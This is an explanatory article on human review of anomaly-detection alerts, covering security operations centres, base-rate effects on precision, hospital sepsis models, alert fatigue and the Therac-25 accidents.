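# Human-in-the-loop anomaly detection and the limits of alerting human operators

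## What does an anomaly detector show the person who watches it?

Anomaly detection is the search for cases that do not fit the usual pattern, such as a login at an odd hour, a heart rate outside a patient's normal range, or a card payment unlike the holder's earlier ones. An anomaly detector scores how far each new case departs from a model of normal behaviour, which is learned from data or supplied by the detector's makers. When a score passes a set threshold, the detector sends an alert. In most serious uses, a person then works out what the case means and makes the decision. Banks, hospitals, network security teams and camera control rooms work this way, as do companies that monitor AI chat accounts and AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks with little supervision.

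*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021), a machine learning research agenda, says that detectors can warn human operators of potential hazards, which is the usual reason for having a person watch one. How much a warning achieves depends on the steps between the raw data and someone's decision.

### From a log entry to a decision

A failed attempt to sign in to a company's cloud account appears in the log as one entry with a name, a time and an address. Microsoft Sentinel, a product that gathers such logs for security teams, adds context. According to Microsoft's *Advanced threat detection with User and Entity Behavior Analytics (UEBA)*, it compares the user's behaviour with their own history, their peers and the whole organisation. It ranks up to twenty peers by shared security groups and mailing lists, giving small groups more weight. One of Microsoft's sample queries finds failed sign-ins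 from a country that is new for the user and uncommon among their peers. Microsoft describes other detectors in the product as learning from a training period, typically 7 to 21 days of one type of event, so they treat whatever happened in that period as normal.

The comparison yields an anomaly score. Splunk, a rival supplier, describes the same sequence: extract features such as login frequency, establish a baseline, measure the deviation, and assign a risk score. Someone must still decide how high a score must be to trigger an alert. *Should I Raise The Red Flag?* (2019), a survey of scoring methods, treats choosing this threshold as a separate problem from modelling normal behaviour. Microsoft Sentinel customers can adjust many of the thresholds and use a test phase to compare the new setting with the old one.

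A case that scores above the detector's threshold becomes an alert and joins a queue. Analysts then triage the alerts, making a first decision about which to close, investigate or escalate. In a security operations centre, the team that monitors an organisation's networks, the most junior staff usually do this. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) describes three tiers of analyst. The first does initial triage, the second investigates incidents, and the third does forensic work and hunts for threats that have not triggered an alert.

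The investigation ends in a verdict, which some detectors also learn from. The verdict should lead to an action, such as blocking the account or phoning the employee, but the person who reaches the verdict may not be the one who can act on it. For *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) interviewed 21 practitioners from seven security operations centres. A lead analyst at a firm that monitors other companies' networks said the team notifies customers but has no authority to shut down communications.

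### Unusual and harmful are different questions

The detector measures how unusual a case is, but the reviewer still has to judge whether it is harmful. Sentinel computes two scores, one from 0 to 10 for a single event and one from 0 to 1 for patterns across several events, and neither is a probability of harm. One can be high while the other is low. Microsoft gives the example of a user performing an operation in its cloud for the first time. The first score is high because the event is new, while the second is low because occasional first-time actions are common and not inherently risky.

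*Reframing Threat Detection* (2019), a description of one detection product, points out that abnormal activity is not necessarily malicious and that malicious activity can look normal. An employee who steals files slowly, during office hours and with a valid password, may never depart far from the baseline. As *Should I Raise The Red Flag?* also notes, a detector could therefore be very accurate at finding anomalies and still be poor at identifying attacks.

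Closing the gap mostly takes knowledge from outside the data. One of the analysts whom Alahmadi and colleagues interviewed recalled a flood of ICMP traffic, the messages that network devices use to test and report on connections. The networking team at the next desk could not explain the traffic, which came from a new security tool that somebody had installed without telling anyone. Another interviewee had a customer who sold a "drop table", which he took to be a fold-down table. Every sale set off an alert for a database attack, because "drop table" is also a command that deletes data. Most tools in these centres use fixed rules rather than learned baselines, but the person reviewing the alerts faces the same difficulty with either.

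Analysts call many such cases "benign triggers", meaning alerts whose condition really occurred, but for a legitimate reason. The interviewees distinguished these from false alarms in the strict sense, where no security-related event took place. Microsoft's documentation describes a similar distinction in Sentinel's closing form, where the analyst must choose between a true positive, a benign positive ("suspicious but expected"), two kinds of false positive (faulty alert logic and faulty data) and "undetermined".

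### What is on the screen

An alert display usually has up to four parts: a score or severity label, the feature that triggered the alert, some raw evidence, and a suggested action. Their form varies by workplace.

| Part of the display | Security operations centre | Hospital ward | Camera control room |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score or severity | A severity label, sometimes a numerical score | A tone and colour for priority, or an early-warning total computed from several vital signs | Often nothing beyond the alert itself |
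| Triggering feature | For example, a first sign-in from a new country | The reading that crossed its limit, such as blood oxygen | A box around the person or vehicle |
| Raw evidence | Log entries, addresses, counts of events | The waveform and recent readings | A short clip and the live picture |
| Suggested action | A playbook, the written procedure for that type of alert | A protocol: repeat the readings, call a doctor | Site instructions: speak over a loudspeaker, call the police |

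The most important difference is how the reviewer can check the alert. A nurse who sees a low oxygen reading can walk to the bed and may find that the sensor has slipped off the patient's finger. A camera operator can look at the live picture. A security analyst can only consult more records, and the one that matters is often in another system.

Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026), in *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, document what alerts showed analysts in six real cases from a European security operations centre. The centre's standard rules generated all six. The analysts there work with three tools: a platform that collects and correlates logs, a case-management system, and a database of the organisation's devices. An alert typically showed the source and destination addresses, a hit count and the firewall's action. In one case, 15 alerts reported suspicious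 network scanning. The source was the organisation's own vulnerability scanner running on its regular schedule, and an analyst could find this out by looking up the address in the device database.

The amount of evidence also doesn't show how serious an anomaly is. A routine Windows check of the internet connection accounted for 31,518 logged events in a day, while an infected machine's attempt to contact its attacker's server produced two. It can even be unclear whether an alarm is false. The paper's summary of cases lists the Windows check as a trivial false positive, but a footnote calls it a true alarm because that particular machine should never have produced such traffic.

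Displays are increasingly designed to supply the missing context. Sentinel puts an incident's alerts on a timeline and, according to Microsoft, lets the analyst learn from similar incidents. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* goes further. It notes that organisations with high safety demands need candidate explanations of how an anomaly arose, and suggests that detectors could help by locating its origin.

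### Alerts that interrupt and alerts that wait

A bedside alarm interrupts the person, as does a drug warning that blocks the prescription screen until the doctor answers it. The designer of such an alert decides when the person must leave their current task to attend to it. Most security alerts wait in a list. Analysts can filter Sentinel's list by status, severity or owner, and Microsoft notes that automation rules may already have done basic triage and assigned the work. A camera system can interrupt the operator by forcing a picture onto the main monitor, or it can add a clip to a queue.

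A person can silence an interrupting alert without thinking about it, and may never read one that appears in a list. Ndichu and colleagues include the second failure among their measures of an overloaded centre. They call it the "uninvestigated rate", which is the share of all alerts on which nobody reaches a decision.

### Counting right and wrong

Every case a detector checks has one of four outcomes. A *hit* is an alert on a true case, meaning the kind the detector is meant to find. A *miss* is a true case without an alert. A *false alarm* is an alert on a harmless case, and a *correct silence* is a harmless case without an alert.

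Suppose that a ward has 200 patients overnight and that 20 of them deteriorate. The detector flags 16 of the 20, and it also flags 18 of the 180 who are well. Three measures follow:

- *Sensitivity*, the share of true cases that the detector flags: 16 / 20, or 80%.
- *False positive rate*, the share of harmless cases that it flags: 18 / 180, or 10%.
- *Precision*, the share of alerts that turn out to be true cases: 16 / 34, or about 47%.

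A lower threshold catches more of the deteriorating patients but also flags more of the well ones, so sensitivity and the false positive rate rise together. Precision also depends on the *base rate*, the share of all cases that are the kind the detector is meant to find (here 10%). It falls as those cases become rarer, even if the detector stays the same.

The nurses on this ward experience the detector's precision directly, since slightly more than half of their alerts come to nothing, but they can't observe its sensitivity this way because a missed case produces no alert. A team can therefore calculate precision from the verdicts in its own queue, but to measure sensitivity it has to look for true cases some other way. Precision also depends on what the detector is meant to find. A benign trigger is a false alarm if the aim is to find attacks and a hit if the aim is to find scans, so a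 precision figure means little unless the reader knows which aim it assumes. Some writers also apply "false positive rate" to the human. Ndichu and colleagues define it as the share of benign alerts that the analyst labels malicious, which measures the reviewer's errors rather than the detector's.

People respond to a detector's silence as well as to its alerts. *Compliance* is acting when the detector raises an alert, as when a nurse goes to the patient's bed. *Reliance* is relaxing when it stays silent, as when the nurse attends to something else because no alarm has sounded. An *override* is dismissing an alert or acting against it, rightly or wrongly. *Alert fatigue* is paying less attention to alerts, and responding to them less, after receiving many of little value. *Automation bias* is trusting a machine's output more than the evidence warrants, by accepting a wrong flag or missing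 what the machine did not flag.

### Where the person stands

"Human in the loop" can describe very different jobs, depending on which of four steps a person still performs: prediction, recommendation, decision or execution. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026) insist on keeping these steps apart in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*.

A human in the loop, in the strict sense, must approve each action before it happens. In another arrangement, often called human *on* the loop, the machine acts by itself while a person monitors it and can intervene. Microsoft Defender, for example, resolves some alerts automatically, and Microsoft directs analysts to a tab where they can see which. A third job is to review the system's overall performance rather than rule on single cases as they arise. The person doing this examines error rates and samples of past decisions, and can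 change the threshold or withdraw the system. The same employee may do more than one of these jobs. Some of the analysts in the study by Alahmadi and colleagues handled alerts day to day and also went back over old ones to tune the rules.

The choice between approval and monitoring can matter a great deal. In 2013 attackers stole customers' card data from the American retailer Target. As Alahmadi and colleagues recount, Target's new detection tool found the malware and raised an alert, staff in Bangalore passed it on to Minneapolis, and nobody there acted. The tool could have automatically deleted the malicious file, but Target's security staff had turned that function off. Such caution is common because a mistaken automatic response can interrupt the business.

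That caution rests on the assumption that a person who learns of a problem from an alert will judge it correctly and act. The assumption might hold under *meaningful human oversight*, which is review by a person who has the evidence, time, skill and authority to change the outcome. Moosmann and colleagues met several of these conditions in their exercise with the six cases, where twelve full-time analysts had their usual tools and half an hour. The analysts reached the right verdict in 60 of 72 decisions, but they also explained the cause correctly in only 22. The 60 is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers classed four of the six cases as false positives, and dismissing every case unread would have matched the researchers' verdicts in 48 decisions. The analysts were a small group of volunteers at one centre, so the figures may not apply elsewhere. The exercise also ended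 with the verdict, so nobody had to disconnect a machine or persuade a customer to do so.

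## Why are most alerts false even when the detector is accurate?

In the exercise at the European security operations centre, two of the six cases were real threats. The share in a working queue is usually much smaller, even with a good detector. Harmless cases can outnumber real threats by so much that wrongly flagging a small fraction of them produces more false alerts than there are real threats.

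### Deriving precision from the base rate

Suppose that a detector checks N cases. Let b be the base rate, s the sensitivity and f the false positive rate. Then b × N of the cases are true, and the detector flags a share s of them, which makes b × s × N true alerts. The other (1 − b) × N cases are harmless, and the detector flags a share f of those, which makes (1 − b) × f × N false alerts. Dividing the true alerts by all the alerts gives the precision, and N cancels:

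precision = (b × s) / (b × s + (1 − b) × f)

This is a form of Bayes' rule, which here converts sensitivity, the chance of an alert given a true case, into precision, the chance of a true case given an alert, which is what the person reading the alert wants to know. On the ward of 200 patients, b × s is 0.1 × 0.8, or 0.08, and (1 − b) × f is 0.9 × 0.1, or 0.09. Precision is 0.08 / 0.17, the same 47% as before. If only 1% of the patients deteriorated, the same detector's precision would be about 7.5%.

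Before any alert, the odds that a patient on the ward is deteriorating are 1 to 9. An alert multiplies those odds by s / f, which is 8 here, raising them to 8 to 9. For half of all alerts to be true, s / f has to equal the odds against deterioration, which are 9 to 1 here. Even a very sensitive detector therefore needs a false positive rate about as small as the base rate.

People tend to overlook the base rate when they judge probabilities by intuition, an error called the *base-rate fallacy*. Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) illustrates it with a medical test that gives the right answer for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people. If the disease affects one person in 10,000, someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill, because the 1% of healthy people who test positive far outnumber the sick. Axelsson admits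 that this result surprised him too.

### Axelsson's argument about intrusion detection

He then applied the rule to software that searches computer records for break-ins. He imagined a small site with a few dozen users and machines that produce a million audit records a day. With two intrusions a day, each affecting ten records, 20 of the million records would come from intrusions, a base rate of 0.002%.

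At that base rate, a detector that caught every intrusion would still need a false positive rate of one in 100,000 for two thirds of its alerts to be true. Cutting its sensitivity to 70% would still leave about 58% of alerts true, but raising the false positive rate to 0.1% would leave only about 2% true, even with perfect sensitivity. Axelsson concluded that the main limit on such a system is its ability to suppress false alarms. When the detector raises no alert, there is almost never an intrusion, even if the detector is bad at finding them, because intrusions are so rare.

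When Axelsson compared this requirement with published tests, every anomaly detector had a false positive rate at least ten times too high. Some other kinds of detector came close to meeting it, including one that looked for the signatures of known attacks. The comparison was rough, since the tests used different data and different units. His base rate was also an assumption, and he conceded that an intruder posing as a legitimate user might affect many more than ten records. He expected that staff would ignore an alarm with 2% precision, but he relied on research in power stations and other industrial plants because he had no experiments on security staff.

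Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, repeated the exercise for a large network. He started from a 2011 figure of 2.5 terabytes of incoming traffic a day, or about 120 million packets (the small units in which networks carry data) an hour. A detector that wrongly flags 0.37% of packets, a rate close to the best in the research he reviewed, would produce about 442,700 false alerts an hour. If each analyst handled 12 alerts an hour, reviewing them all would take nearly 37,000 analysts working at the same time.

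Erbacher's total is a poor estimate of anyone's workload, because no organisation would have people review packets one at a time, and he accepts that the problem is smaller when the detector examines whole sessions. But the total does show that an error rate that looks small in a research paper may be useless without the number of cases it applies to.

### One day's alerts and eight analysts

Suppose a network has a million events a day, 20 of them attacks. A detector with a sensitivity of 90% and a false positive rate of 0.1% flags 18 of the attacks and about 1,000 of the 999,980 harmless events. Its precision is 18 / 1,018, or about 1.8%.

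The alerts are still informative, because a flagged event has about a one in 57 chance of being an attack, compared with one in 50,000 for an event picked at random. But at ten minutes an alert, reviewing the whole queue takes about 170 hours of labour. Eight analysts with six working hours each can review 288 alerts, or 28% of the queue. If they pick at random, they will review about 5 of the 18 real attacks in it. The other 13 will go unreviewed, and the detector has missed two more.

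Real teams try to do better than picking alerts at random by sorting the queue or screening it with a second model. A more sensitive detector would hardly help them, because even perfect sensitivity would add only two true alerts and raise precision to just under 2%. The false positive rate would have to fall from 0.1% to 0.027% to cut the queue to 288 alerts without losing any of the 18 attacks, and about 94% of the alerts would still be false.

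The same detector looks excellent when attacks are common:

| Attacks per million events | True alerts | False alerts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400,000 | 360,000 | 600 | 99.8% |
| 10,000 | 9,000 | 990 | 90% |
| 1,000 | 900 | 999 | 47% |
| 100 | 90 | 1,000 | 8% |
| 20 | 18 | 1,000 | 1.8% |

The first row resembles a real research dataset, cited by Erbacher, in which 40% of the test cases were attacks. Precision measured on such data does not indicate precision in use, though sensitivity and the false positive rate may carry over if the test cases are similar to real ones.

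Accuracy, the share of all cases that the detector classifies correctly, is also a poor guide. The detector in the example scores 99.9%, but one that never raised an alert would score 99.998%. Erbacher rejects the measure for intrusion detection because harmless cases correctly left unflagged dominate the score. He also found researchers using "false alarm rate" for the share of harmless cases flagged, the share of alerts that are false, and the share of attacks missed. For the detector in the example, these definitions give 0.1%, 98.2% and 10% respectively.

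Stamp (2022) developed a detector for attackers' misuse of legitimate Windows programs, described in *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning*. The detector averaged 99.4% accuracy in testing, and it flagged all 83 malicious commands in a trial where Windows Defender flagged 8. On a live stream of commands from many client machines, it produced far more false positives than Stamp expected. Stamp attributes this to the base rate, which is plausible, though harmless commands unlike those in the training data could also have contributed. Stamp advised that such a detector should not raise alerts directly, or should at least have its output filtered first.

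A detector can produce many false alerts even if it waits for many suspicious signs to coincide. Pollanen (2025), in *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure*, describes a system that tracks 1,000 attributes of each person, where an innocent person has a 0.5% chance of matching on each one. The chance of matching on 15 attributes named in advance is about 3 in 10^35. But if the system flags anyone who matches on *any* 15 of the 1,000, false alerts are much more likely. An innocent person matches on five attributes on average and has a 0.0226% chance of reaching 15, which makes about 226 false alerts in a city of a million innocent people.

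Collecting data on more attributes produces more false alerts unless the threshold also rises. With 2,000 attributes and the threshold still at 15, the same formula gives over 80,000 false alerts. These numbers are illustrative, because the model assumes that matches are independent, and real habits and movements are not.

### Where to set the threshold

A low-precision detector may still have the right threshold, if misses are expensive enough. Let p be the probability that a particular case is true, given everything the detector has measured. Staying silent costs something only if the case is true, so its expected cost is p × the cost of a miss. Raising an alert wastes effort only if the case is harmless, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × the cost of a false alarm. The detector should therefore alert when

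p × cost of a miss > (1 − p) × cost of a false alarm

or, after rearranging, when

p > cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

Suppose a missed attack costs $10,000 and a false alarm costs $10 of an analyst's time. An alert is then worth raising whenever the probability of an attack is above 10 / 10,010, or about 0.1%, so even an alert with a 99.8% chance of being false is worth raising.

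This threshold applies to the weakest alert in the queue. Precision is normally higher than the threshold because it is an average over all the alerts, including much stronger ones. The rule also needs a probability, and many anomaly scores are not probabilities. In that case, whoever sets the threshold has to estimate from past verdicts how often cases with a given score were true. Finally, the rule assumes that an alert on a true case prevents the loss. If nobody acts on the alert, the organisation pays for the review and still suffers the loss.

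People with different costs will want different thresholds for the same detector. A vendor whose product misses a widely reported attack may lose customers, while the customers pay for the time analysts spend on false alarms. If a false alarm costs the vendor the equivalent of $1 and a miss still costs $10,000, the vendor's threshold is about 0.01%. Alahmadi and colleagues observe that vendors have competed on detecting threats and so have concentrated on avoiding misses.

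For the eight overworked analysts, a false alarm costs much more than their wages. The ten minutes spent on it could have gone to another alert, and an alert opened at random has a 1.8% chance of being a real attack. By the $10,000 figure, those minutes are worth about $177 in prevented losses. Putting $177 into the rule gives a threshold of about 1.7%, well over a hundred times the vendor's. Neither side has made a mistake, but the vendor leaves out a cost that the analysts bear, and the analysts don't have time to review every alert that would be worth reviewing if they had more staff.

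Analysts sometimes send their customers too many alarms, just as vendors do to analysts. An engineer at a company that monitors other firms' networks told Alahmadi and colleagues that most analysts are afraid not to pass an alarm on, and so pass on a great many "to be on the safe side". Others mentioned possible fines. The people who write detection rules face a similar tradeoff. A narrow rule misses variants of an attack, but one interviewee complained that rules broad enough to catch the latest threats go off so often that nobody has time to review the results.

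### What security teams find in their queues

Before their interviews, Alahmadi and colleagues surveyed 20 practitioners. Fourteen agreed that their tools frequently produce false positives, and two disagreed. Respondents were almost evenly split on missed threats. Estimates of precision varied widely. One respondent estimated one real threat in every 100 alerts investigated, and another estimated 50 in 200.

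The "99%" in the study's title is one lead analyst's impression from experience rather than a count. The analyst said that 99% of the centre's alarms were false positives and that the team still had to look at them. Alahmadi and colleagues argue that most of these alerts were benign triggers rather than false alarms in the strict sense. One manager described rules that search for vulnerable versions of Java, a common software platform. The rules work as intended, but they produce a large number of alerts because many companies run old versions of Java.

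A vendor can correct a rule that fires on the wrong data, but it usually can't prevent benign triggers by improving the rule, because recognizing them depends on something that only the customer knows. One team investigated heavy outgoing traffic from a customer to another company before discovering that the customer had recently bought that company.

The study covers only seven centres, five of them in the UK, and Alahmadi and colleagues recruited participants through existing contacts. It explains well what analysts mean by a false positive, but readers cannot use it to estimate how common false positives are.

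Logs are better evidence of how often alerts are true. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers*, analysed 115 million network alerts from one working operations centre, covering 2018 to 2022. According to Ndichu and colleagues, about 0.01% of that centre's daily alerts, or one in 10,000, were linked to a true attack, far below the 1.8% in the worked example. This figure comes from a single centre, and it would presumably be higher if failed attempts counted as true cases, as they might for a team that wants to know who is trying to get in.

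Much of what people quote about alert volume comes from surveys by security vendors, which deserve less weight. Erbacher cites a FireEye survey of senior security executives at large companies, in which 37% said they received more than 10,000 alerts a month. FireEye reported that 52% of alerts were false positives. Dark Reading's *SOC Teams* reports a similar survey by Vectra, another vendor, in which hundreds of security professionals complained of an overwhelming volume of false alarms.

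Both companies sell products they can present as the remedy. Executives are also removed from the daily handling of alerts, and their survey answers are estimates unless someone has counted. Worse, the 52% figure means little when respondents may disagree about whether a benign trigger is a false positive. It can hardly measure the same thing as the one centre's logs, in which about 99.99% of alerts had no link to a true attack. The surveys are reasonable evidence that security staff are unhappy with their tools, but poor evidence of any false positive rate.

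### Sepsis alerts in hospitals

Precision can also be low where the base rate is much higher. Sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, affects a few percent of hospital patients, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, a supplier of electronic health records, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

A team under Andrew Wong published an independent test of the model in 2021. *Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care* reports that the test found a sensitivity of 33%, a precision of 12% and an AUC of 0.63. The AUC is the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis higher than one who does not, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The detector was weak, so the base rate was only part of the problem. Still, its precision was not unusual. In *External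 validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024) cite a range of 5.8% to 54% for sepsis alerts in emergency departments.

In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis model, built with a different method and adjustable to each hospital's data. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 patient visits at four American health systems in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. It performed better than the first version at every site. At thresholds that caught 60% of sepsis cases, its precision was 13% to 26%, compared with 7% to 14% for the old model.

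| Health system | Base rate of sepsis | False positive rate | AUC | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 17% | 0.82 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 12% | 0.85 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.5% | 6% | 0.90 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 4% | 0.92 | 20% |

The model distinguished patients with sepsis from those without it best at MetroHealth, where it also had the lowest false positive rate. But its alerts were less likely to be correct there than in Oregon, because sepsis was less than a third as common. A hospital therefore can't assume that a model will be as precise for its own patients as it was at another hospital.

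The precision figures count each visit once, although the model issues a new score every 15 minutes. Wong and colleagues also found that staff would have to deal with, or silence, 21 to 35 high scores, depending on the site, to catch one case of sepsis arising within the next 12 hours.

A model is also harder to test once it is in use, because its alerts can change what doctors do. The study defined sepsis partly by whether doctors had ordered cultures and antibiotics, so an alert that prompted those orders could help create the case that appeared to confirm it. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this may have inflated the results, though the rate of sepsis at the four sites did not change noticeably after the new model was introduced.

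Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) avoided the difficulty in a preprint, *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, by studying the second version while it ran at three Massachusetts hospitals without showing clinicians its scores. Of 31,951 hospital stays, 3.3% involved sepsis, and the model had a sensitivity of 62% and a false positive rate of 12.4%. Bayes' rule then gives a precision of about 14.6%, close to the 14.5% they reported. At that precision, there are about six false alerts for every true one.

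That calculation used only the highest score from each stay. When Tuttle and colleagues instead assessed the scores hour by hour, and counted an alert as true only if sepsis followed within eight hours, precision fell to about 4%, or 24 false alerts for every true one. This is closer to what a nurse or doctor would face during a shift.

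## Why do people stop responding to alerts?

A sepsis model produced 24 false alerts for every true one in Tuttle and colleagues' hourly count. A nurse receiving alerts at that ratio would probably answer them more slowly over time, and might stop answering. Hospital staff and researchers call this alert fatigue, but the phrase covers at least four mechanisms. People may learn that a source is unreliable and discount it. They may get more alerts than they can think about, or grow so used to a message that they no longer take it in. Even people who examine the evidence are more likely to overlook a true case when true cases are rare.

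The mechanisms can operate together, but they make different predictions and call for different remedies.

| Mechanism | What it predicts | Remedy that would follow |
|---|---|---|
| Learned discounting | Response falls with the precision of the source, and recovers only after people have seen the source improve | Raise precision, or separate strong alerts from weak ones |
| Overload | Response falls with the number and difficulty of alerts, even if all are true, and recovers as soon as the load drops | Fewer alerts per person, or more time |
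| Habituation | Response to a message falls with exposure, even if the message stays true and useful | Retire the message or change how it looks |
| Rare-target effect | People miss more of the true cases among the alerts they do examine | Mix known test cases into the work |

### Distrust after false alarms

In *Cry Wolf* (1984), the psychologist Shlomo Breznitz described the *false-alarm effect*, the credibility a warning system loses when the danger it warns of never arrives. *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability* (Bliss, Gilson and Deaton, 1995) measured how closely people's responses follow an alarm's precision. In the study, 138 students did a demanding coordination task while aircraft cockpit alarms sounded. The share of true alarms was 25%, 50% or 75%. About 90% of the students responded to roughly the share of alarms they expected to be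 true, which is called *probability matching*. The rest followed an all-or-none strategy.

Probability matching is a poor strategy if nothing distinguishes a true alarm from a false one. When 75% of alarms are true, someone who answers a random 75% of them makes the right choice 62.5% of the time (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25), compared with 75% for someone who answers every alarm.

At low precision, an analyst using this strategy would miss almost all real attacks. In the network with 1,018 alerts a day, 18 are real attacks, so precision is 1.8%. An analyst who responded to 1.8% of alerts would open 18 a day at random and find a real attack about once every three days. Bliss and colleagues tested nothing below 25%, so this example illustrates the strategy but doesn't predict what analysts do.

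People don't always adjust this closely to precision. In the driving experiments of *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* (2026), participants watched road scenes for hazards while a system sounded warnings. Once the system began to give false alarms, they ignored its warnings at both the higher and the lower level of reliability. Some earlier simulator studies also found similar compliance rates despite different false alarm rates. This may be because drivers can see the road for themselves and so rely less on warnings.

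Designers of detectors often have to choose between more false alarms and more misses. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, compared how each kind of error affects people. Thirty-two students used a joystick to keep a drifting target in place while they watched a gauge. They had to press a key when the gauge left its safe range, which they could only tell by doing some mental arithmetic. One group had no alarm, and another had an alarm that was always right. The other two groups had alarms that were right in 48 of 80 trials but made opposite errors. One alarm caught all 40 failures and added 32 false alarms, while the other gave no false alarms but missed 32 of the 40 failures. The students knew in advance which kind of error to expect.

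Students with the false-alarm-prone aid, which caught every failure, took 1.91 seconds on average to report a failure, compared with 0.88 seconds for students with the miss-prone aid and 0.82 seconds for those with no aid. The false-alarm group was also worse than the other two at telling failures from normal readings.

These students still responded to the alarm. They reported 93% of the failures it announced, but apparently only after checking the gauge, and they wrongly agreed with about a third of the false alarms. Their reliance on the alarm suffered as well as their compliance. Because this alarm never missed a failure, they could safely have ignored the gauge whenever the alarm was silent. Yet during the silences their joystick control was worse than in the group with the perfect alarm, presumably because they kept looking at the gauge.

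Dixon and his co-authors concluded that false alarms do more harm than misses. Their gauge results support this, but the two error-prone groups did not differ significantly on the joystick task. Each group had only about eight students, and a failure occurred in half of the trials, far more often than in a hospital or a security team's queue. The false-alarm group also heard 72 alarms, compared with 8 for the miss-prone group, so interruptions may explain some of the apparent distrust.

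### Too many alerts, or the same one again

Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, looked for overload and habituation in the records of 112 doctors and nurse practitioners at a network of community health centres in and around New York. Between January 2010 and June 2013, these clinicians received almost 1.3 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations, and about 326,000 alerts about drug interactions and allergies. The typical clinician accepted about one in five reminders and fewer than 1% of the drug alerts.

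Clinicians with more patients did not accept fewer reminders, which suggests that workload in general did not cause the overrides. But the likelihood of accepting a reminder was 30% lower for each additional reminder per visit. About a quarter of the reminders were repeats, meaning the same clinician had already seen the same reminder about the same patient that year. Acceptance was 10% lower for each five-percentage-point rise in the share of repeats. The drug alerts showed a similar pattern for repeats, but acceptance was already so close to zero that the effect was not statistically significant after adjustment for other factors.

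Part of the 30% drop in acceptance may occur because clinicians only have time to act on a fixed number of reminders. The median clinician received 3.2 reminders per visit. If that rose to 4.2 and the clinician acted on the same number as before, the acceptance rate would fall by 24% without any loss of attention. This would still be overload, but it would come from too little time in the visit, so a better-looking reminder would not help.

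The effect of repeated alerts can also be interpreted in more than one way. Ancker and colleagues used repeats as a proxy for uninformative alerts because they could not review a million alerts by hand. When clinicians overrode a reminder the first time, they overrode 88% of its later repeats for that patient, compared with 52% when they had accepted it the first time. This could be inattention, but it could equally be consistent judgement, since a patient who refused a vaccine in March may refuse it again in June.

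To test for habituation, Ancker and colleagues followed six newly introduced reminders to see whether acceptance started high and then declined. It did so for only one, a flu vaccine reminder for patients over 65, probably because many patients had already had the vaccine elsewhere by late in the season. Six reminders are a small sample, and the clinicians were already receiving more than 4,000 reminders a year, so they may have been used to reminders in general before any of the six appeared. The researchers also cite a trial with the opposite result, in which doctors' response to alerts about recruiting patients for research fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

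Doctors describe something very like habituation. Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues interviewed 20 junior doctors from ten Australian hospital sites for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (2026). Many said they recognised an alert by its title, colour or layout and dismissed it without reading the rest. One compared the work to "whack-a-mole". Some had become more careful after a mistake or a change of role, but they tended to fall back into the old pattern. The interviewees were volunteers, recruited partly through the researchers' own contacts, so their answers can't be used to estimate how common the experience is.

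The interviews and the New York records are compatible if people dismiss pop-ups out of habit, whatever the message. A test that follows one message at a time would then miss the habit, because people would already have it when a new message first appeared. Changing one alert's colour or wording would not help much either.

### Error messages on the Therac-25

The best-known case of operators habituated to error messages is the Therac-25, a computer-controlled machine for treating cancer with radiation. Between 1985 and 1987, it gave massive overdoses to six patients in the United States and Canada, several of whom died. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructs what happened.

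The machine often stopped with a terse message, and for many faults the operator could resume treatment by pressing a single key, P for "proceed". At a clinic in Hamilton, Ontario, in July 1985, the machine stopped a few seconds into a treatment and displayed a message that it had delivered no dose. The operator pressed P, and kept trying each time the machine stopped again, until it suspended the treatment after the fifth stop. Operators there were used to frequent malfunctions that had never harmed a patient.

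In Tyler, Texas, in March 1986, a Therac-25 radiation therapy machine displayed the message "Malfunction 54" and showed a dose far below the one prescribed. The operator pressed P to proceed, and the machine delivered a second overdose. An operator later testified that she had become insensitive to malfunctions because the messages were so common and most had nothing to do with patient safety. She had also been led to believe that the machine's many safety mechanisms made an overdose virtually impossible.

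Habituation explains why the operators pressed the key so readily, but so does learned discounting, since every earlier message had turned out to be harmless. Closer attention would not have been enough either, because the manual did not explain Malfunction 54 in terms an operator could use and the display showed the wrong dose. An operator who read the screen carefully would have had good reason to continue. The designers had also given a lethal fault the same kind of message and one-key response as a trivial one. Any request that people nearly always clear with one keypress, including an AI agent's approval prompt, encourages this habit.

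### Overlooking what is rarely there

A person can trust an alert, have time for it, read it carefully and still miss the threat. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, showed that people searching images become much less accurate when their target is rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025) reports that participants missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

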